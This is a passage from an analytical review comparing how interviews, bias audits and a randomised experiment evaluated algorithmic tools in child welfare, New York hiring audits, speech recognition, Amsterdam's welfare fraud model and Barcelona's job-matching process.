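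The workshops are weak evidence of how common these views are. In a survey, 19 of 32 participants disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, and five agreed. But according to the paper's appendix, 19 people moved from neutral to disagreement during the workshop, and no other answers to this question changed. If both figures are right, nobody disagreed beforehand. The researchers nevertheless say the workshops did not significantly change people's views.

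People may have changed their answers simply because they had learned what the tools were. However, the researchers also let later groups read earlier groups' comments in a shared document, and they had recruited 13 people through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates. None of this makes the objections wrong, because the strength of an argument against judging parents by other people's histories depends on its reasoning, not on how many people make it.

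### What auditors found inside the tool

*The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) is an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on civil rights and has long been wary of such software. The auditors obtained the tool's weights, which determine how much each fact adds to a score. They also obtained data from reports made between 2010 and 2014, which were very similar to the data the developers had used. They concentrated on the version in use in July 2021, when Cheng and colleagues were interviewing staff.

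The auditors looked for technical choices that worked as policies, rather than trying to decide whether the tool was fair. One such choice was to give each household a single label. In their example, a family's children are aged 5, 10 and 15 and have scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score puts the whole family in the high-risk group, for which investigation is the default. Under this policy, 33% of Black households were labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The two groups were much more alike when the auditors looked at children's individual scores. Household size did not explain the difference.

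One argument for using the highest score is that an investigator visits a home, not a single child, so danger to any child there may justify a visit. The county already required staff to assess every child in a report before it had the tool. The audit doesn't refute this argument, but it shows the policy's downsides and whom they affect. The developers had mostly reported the tool's performance for individual children, which hid those downsides.

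Another choice was to use facts that a family can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail. That was true of 65% of Black households and 40% of others. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study of staff, a screener rejected this kind of evidence, saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

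The auditors retrained the model without these permanent markers. They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random child who later went into care above a random child who did not. The AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the markers added almost nothing to the predictions. Removing them also did little to reduce the racial gap in recommended investigations, which fell from 17.4 points to 15.6 in reports that involved five or more people. The audit is strong evidence that the county didn't need the markers, but weaker evidence that they caused most of the disparity.

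Staff thought that using public services raised a family's score, and the audit supports this for mental health and addiction services. The auditors found people whose data were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of using these public services. Scores were up to three points higher for those with the record. Staff may have been less accurate about welfare benefits. Cheng and colleagues quote a county document from the time of the tool's first version, which says that receiving benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families.

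The mental health records raised a further concern because they can reveal a disability. HRDAG (2023), a human rights research group that worked with the ACLU, reports that the ACLU and the US Department of Justice both feared the tool was "forever flagging" disabled parents. Cheng and colleagues do not report any interviewee mentioning disability law, and staff could not see how much weight the tool gave to any one record.

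### A randomised experiment in another county

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested whether giving staff a score protects children, which none of the work above shows. They ran their experiment in a county they don't name and used hospital records from Colorado. Vaithianathan, who led the team behind the Allegheny tool, also led the development of the tool they tested. Like the Allegheny tool, it predicted foster care within two years on a scale from 1 to 20, but it used only child welfare records, and no score made an investigation mandatory.

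Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They could see the tool's score for a randomly chosen set of families but not for the rest. The study had a sample of 4,681, and workers consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions. Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, but the teams directed more of their investigations to children who were being harmed.

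They did not do this by following the scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved them the work of piecing together a family's history, which let them focus more on the new allegation and what had changed. The screeners in Allegheny County had also complained that their tool ignored the allegation. A score that leaves something out may do little harm if staff know what is missing and have time to look at it.

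Hospital admissions are a better test than foster care because the agency does not decide which children go to hospital, and an injury prevented by an investigation counts as a success. Admissions miss a lot of neglect and include accidents, but random assignment should have spread the accidents evenly between the two groups.

The results on race are less certain. The gap in harm between Black children and others was roughly half as large in the group with the tool, but this reduction was not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, or about 190 children. The evidence on investigations was clearer. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children much more often than others, even after Grimon and Mills allowed for differences in risk. With it, they investigated Black children with low scores about as often as other children with similarly low scores.

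This result appears to conflict with the Allegheny study because the two make different comparisons. The Allegheny study mainly compared staff against the tool itself, and found that staff reduced a racial gap that the tool would have created. The experiment compared staff who had a tool with staff who did not. The closest Allegheny equivalents are the small fall in the gap after the tool arrived, from 7.8 points to 7.1, and the analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues, both of which agree with the experiment.

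Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, since the law and practical problems ruled out trying it. They concluded that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have alone, both at preventing harm and at treating groups equally. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues about the danger of automation, though in the experiment the children whom staff protected from extra investigations were mainly Hispanic and low-income children.

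The 21% figure does not apply to Allegheny County, where nearly half of the children in the records were Black, the tool used jail and health records, and some scores made investigation the default. The tool's developers also lead the research programme that included the experiment. Grimon and Mills registered their plans in advance, which limits selective reporting, but an independent trial in a county with more Black families would be very useful.

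### Which question each method settled

The county's records showed that staff decisions were more equal than the tool's would have been, at least by screening rates, and this result held after a large correction to the data. The interviews and observations showed what staff thought they were deciding, and therefore why accuracy at predicting foster care was not a fair test of their work. The auditors identified which design choices raised some families' scores, which neither staff nor parents could have worked out for themselves. The experiment established whether a score can help staff prevent injuries, but only for one tool in one county.

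More data on Allegheny County would not settle the open question of whether the state should judge parents by what happened in other families. The experiment still matters to that debate because people who oppose prediction on principle now have to say why the principle matters more than the injuries a tool might prevent. Supporters have to explain why parents should accept a score they are not allowed to see.

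## Interviews and audits compared in hiring, speech recognition and welfare

Allegheny County is unusual because researchers used several methods to study the same tool. The evidence elsewhere is patchier. In New York, one team interviewed people who audit hiring software, and others analysed the audits that employers published. In speech recognition, one team counted errors and another asked users to keep diaries. Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias, while a council representing claimants argued against the model.

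### What New York's hiring law requires

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results by race and sex. The main figure is the impact ratio, so if a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men to the next stage, the summary reports a ratio for women of 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. This is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, but the law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a low ratio has still complied with it, although other discrimination laws apply.

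When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a pass or fail, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer then interviews only the top 50, and 18 of them are women, women get interviews at 0.56 times the rate of men. The published ratio would be correct but would not show this gap in interviews.

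### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the system well. They sent 42 invitations to auditors named in published reports and to people found through their own contacts and interviewees' recommendations. The interviews took place in the second half of 2023, and two researchers coded each one.

Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but thought it worked badly, largely because it left important terms open. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software differently, so that only one needs an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use meets the definition,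 and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

The auditors also disagreed about what "independent" meant. Some thought an independent auditor could both measure a problem and advise the client on how to fix it. Others thought an auditor who gave advice was no longer independent, and two avoided calling themselves auditors for this reason. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called that independent.

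The meaning of "data" was also open to interpretation. One auditor said that the city gave so little guidance on sampling that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do it. Another described clients who concluded that their tools could not be biased because they didn't collect data on ethnicity or gender. One client had no record of applicants' gender and assumed that half were men and half were women, because that is roughly true of the US population. A reader could not tell from a published table that an impact ratio was based on that assumption.

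The interviews are good evidence of what the law's terms mean in practice, because auditors and their clients decide how to apply them. The auditors have a commercial interest in a stricter law, which would bring them more work, and some of the researchers had commented publicly on the city's draft rules. But an auditor gains little by describing clients who made up their data. A bigger limitation is that the study provides little evidence about employers who decided that the law did not apply to them, since they had no reason to hire an auditor.

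Job applicants are missing too. One auditor said applicants' needs were very different from a business's, and did not think auditors had to satisfy both.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The researchers checked what the students found and also wrote to the employers. They obtained audit reports from 18 employers and the notices that tell applicants about a tool from 13.

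About 95% of these employers had no published audit, but that doesn't show how many broke the law, because nobody knows how many it covered. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have kept its audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

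According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in the interview study had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then did not publish the audit. Searching employers' websites, as the count did, could not have revealed this. But the auditors knew only their own clients, so the missing percentage can't be calculated from their accounts.

### Are the tools biased?

The interviews and the published figures seem to conflict on how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, and only nine were below 0.8. But they also report that auditors in the companion interviews thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, broke the rule.

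Selective publication could explain much of this. Suppose 100 employers have a tool audited, and half of them find a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only two of the 50 with bad results do, the public will see 22 audits. Two of those (9%) will show a ratio below 0.8, compared with half of all 100 audits. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them. Wright and colleagues say that their data fit this explanation but can't prove it. They found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

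The two sides were also counting different things. The auditors were talking about tools, while the nine low figures were individual ratios. The average report contained about 30 ratios, so the nine could have come from as few as one or as many as nine of the 13 reports.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) counted by audit instead. Of the 116 audits it collected, published up to November 2024, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This share is much closer to what the auditors said. But it doesn't mean that 53% of the tools are biased, because an audit that reports dozens of ratios may well have a low one by chance, especially for a small group.

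Missing data add more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, so the auditors left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference these people could make. Suppose that a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ people known to belong to a group, and that $x$ more applicants of unknown background all belonged to it too. The group's true selection rate would then lie between

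$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the impact ratio (the women's selection rate divided by the men's) is 0.75. The tool might also have screened 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 30/150, or 20%, and the ratio would fall to 0.5. If it selected all 50 instead, the women's rate would be 80/150, or 53%, and the ratio would rise to 1.33.

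Gerchick and colleagues don't expect these extreme cases to happen. If they did, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants were instead spread across groups in the same way as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. The interviews help explain the gaps. Auditors described clients who didn't collect the data and software vendors who were reluctant to share it.

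When an employer has too few real records, the law lets auditors use test data. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which cannot be used to assess the tool. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least have "black-box access", meaning that they can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. An auditor could then submit test pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Any consistent difference in the scores would come from the software, not from the mix of applicants.

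Many auditors want to go further than the law's formula. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues, from its authors' experience of testing such systems, that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Who checks the auditors' clients

Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was equipped to enforce the law. A later review by the New York State Comptroller supports them, calling the department's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

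The department had relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they haven't been told about. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale advised its clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement. If enforcement increases, more employers may publish audits, and the published ratios may get worse simply because employers can no longer hide the bad ones.

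### Speech recognition

Researchers usually judge speech recognition software by its word error rate. They count the words the software got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words the person said. If someone says "call my aunt tonight" and the software writes "call my ant", it has made two errors in four words, a rate of 0.5.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems made by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

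In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied how speech recognition errors affect people. They asked Black Americans to keep diaries about using the technology. Being misheard made participants think about their race and where they came from, and feel that the technology had not been made for them. Participants also changed how they spoke so that it would understand them.

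These studies answer different questions. A word error rate gives every word the same weight, so it counts a dropped "the" as much as a mangled name, and it doesn't record whether an error was insulting. The diaries can't show that Black users were misheard more often than white users, because that comparison needs data from both groups.

If people adjust their speech for a device, as the diaries suggest, recordings of them talking to it will make the software look fairer in an audit than it is, because the adjustments prevent some errors. Koenecke and colleagues avoided this problem by using recordings of people talking to an interviewer. But long conversations may be harder to transcribe than the short commands people give their phones, so error rates in everyday use could have been lower for everyone.

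Both studies describe software from around 2020. In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) compared four newer speech models and found that they still made more errors on African American Vernacular English than on mainstream American English. These were research models, so the test does not show how large the gap is in the products people use now.

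### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that officials should investigate for fraud. In June 2025 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, published an investigation of the project. The city had made a serious effort to make the model fair, leaving out details such as nationality and gender and testing it for bias before trying it on real applicants.

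The first version failed, wrongly flagging non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, which greatly reduced the gap in tests. But when the city ran a pilot on new applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men, and the city ended the project.

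A model that treats groups equally on old cases may not do so on new ones, because the applicants may differ. The old cases also came from earlier investigations, so they were not a random sample of applicants. Only the pilot could show what the adjusted model would do in practice.

The Participation Council, which represents people on benefits to the city, had the more basic complaint that the system started by suspecting people who had asked for help. Equal error rates would not have resolved this complaint, nor would they have satisfied the parents who opposed prediction in child welfare.

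The council objected to flagging people in this way at all, whereas the pilot failed because of who the model flagged. The city's tests therefore didn't conflict with the council's objections, and the pilot's failure didn't prove the council right.

The council's view is weaker evidence than interviews would be, because the council took a position on behalf of claimants, some of whom may have disagreed with it. An interviewer could have asked claimants whether they would accept a model if it led to fewer investigations of honest people.

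### Testing a whole hiring process

A test of the software alone can miss unfairness that comes from the people who use it. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, carried out for the auditing firm Eticas. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

Galdón-Clavell divides the process into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. A commercial platform called TalentClue searches for candidates and returns a set of profiles. The analyst shortlists some of them, and the employer interviews candidates and makes the final decision.

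Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The shortlists looked less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
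| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Women did about as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs, but worse for full-time and better-paid ones. The overall share of women hired would not show this difference.

Galdón-Clavell also says that an audit under New York's law would have found the system non-discriminatory. That is doubtful, because the law covers who advances at each stage where an employer uses a tool, not just who gets hired. In 2017, about 18% of candidates in Barcelona were shortlisted, and the rate for men was about 6.5 points higher than for women. If there were similar numbers of men and women, the impact ratio was about 0.7, which a New York audit of the shortlists would have shown. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points and the ratio was nearly 0.9. Galdón-Clavell also describes the 391 employers in the New York study as "covered" by the law, but the study's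 main point was that nobody could tell whether they were.

The audit can't show what caused the gaps. Nearly a quarter of the records did not include the candidate's gender, and none included skills or work experience. The same candidate could appear in many records, so the half a million pairings are weaker evidence than half a million different candidates would be. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that the data can't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the pool of candidates. Black-box access to TalentClue would have helped isolate the platform's effect, but the vendor did not reveal how its matching worked, even to the agency.

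Interviews could provide some of the missing information. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of which filters or keywords they use. A researcher could ask the analysts which ones they use or, better, watch them fill a few vacancies.

Someone also needs to explain the audit's oddest result, which is that the data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Some employers may ask for nobody close to retirement, as clients did in the Danish hiring study, but it would be surprising if that removed everyone in the group. Galdón-Clavell notes that the cause could be how the data was cleaned. An employee who knew the database might be able to resolve this quickly.

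### When interviews and audits agree

People can describe harms that no existing metric was meant to measure, such as having to change their voice for a machine. They may also care most about something other than the largest disparity. Auditors often assume that large disparities in important areas such as hiring matter most. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) tests this assumption by looking for disparities in a range of everyday activities, then examining whether their size and setting match the cases that people think should take priority.

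Audits can find disparities that no individual could notice. At the rates for full-time jobs in Barcelona, a woman considered for 100 vacancies would make about nine shortlists, and a man about 12. Luck could easily move either number by three, and neither person would know how the other had done. Interviewing more women would not reveal the gap, because they would not know how men had done either.

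Agreement between interviews and audits is more reassuring when neither prompted the other. Mengesha co-wrote the 2020 audit of speech recognition before leading the diary study, which set out to learn how the known errors affected people. The diaries add a lot to the audit, but they are not an independent discovery of the disparity.

The two early New York studies also share authors, and Wright and colleagues used the auditors' interviews to interpret their own figures. This was sensible, but it means the studies don't separately confirm that employers hide bad results. The Comptroller's review better confirms what auditors said about enforcement, because different people checked the department's work directly. In Allegheny County, too, staff criticised what the tool predicted before anyone found the errors in the accuracy figures.

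Researchers could learn more from agreement between interviews and audits by asking people, before they see an audit's results, which groups they expect the system to treat worst. If researchers had done this in Amsterdam before the pilot, many people would probably have named migrants. The pilot would have shown that they were wrong about the adjusted model, and researchers could then have asked whether that changed anyone's mind about using it.
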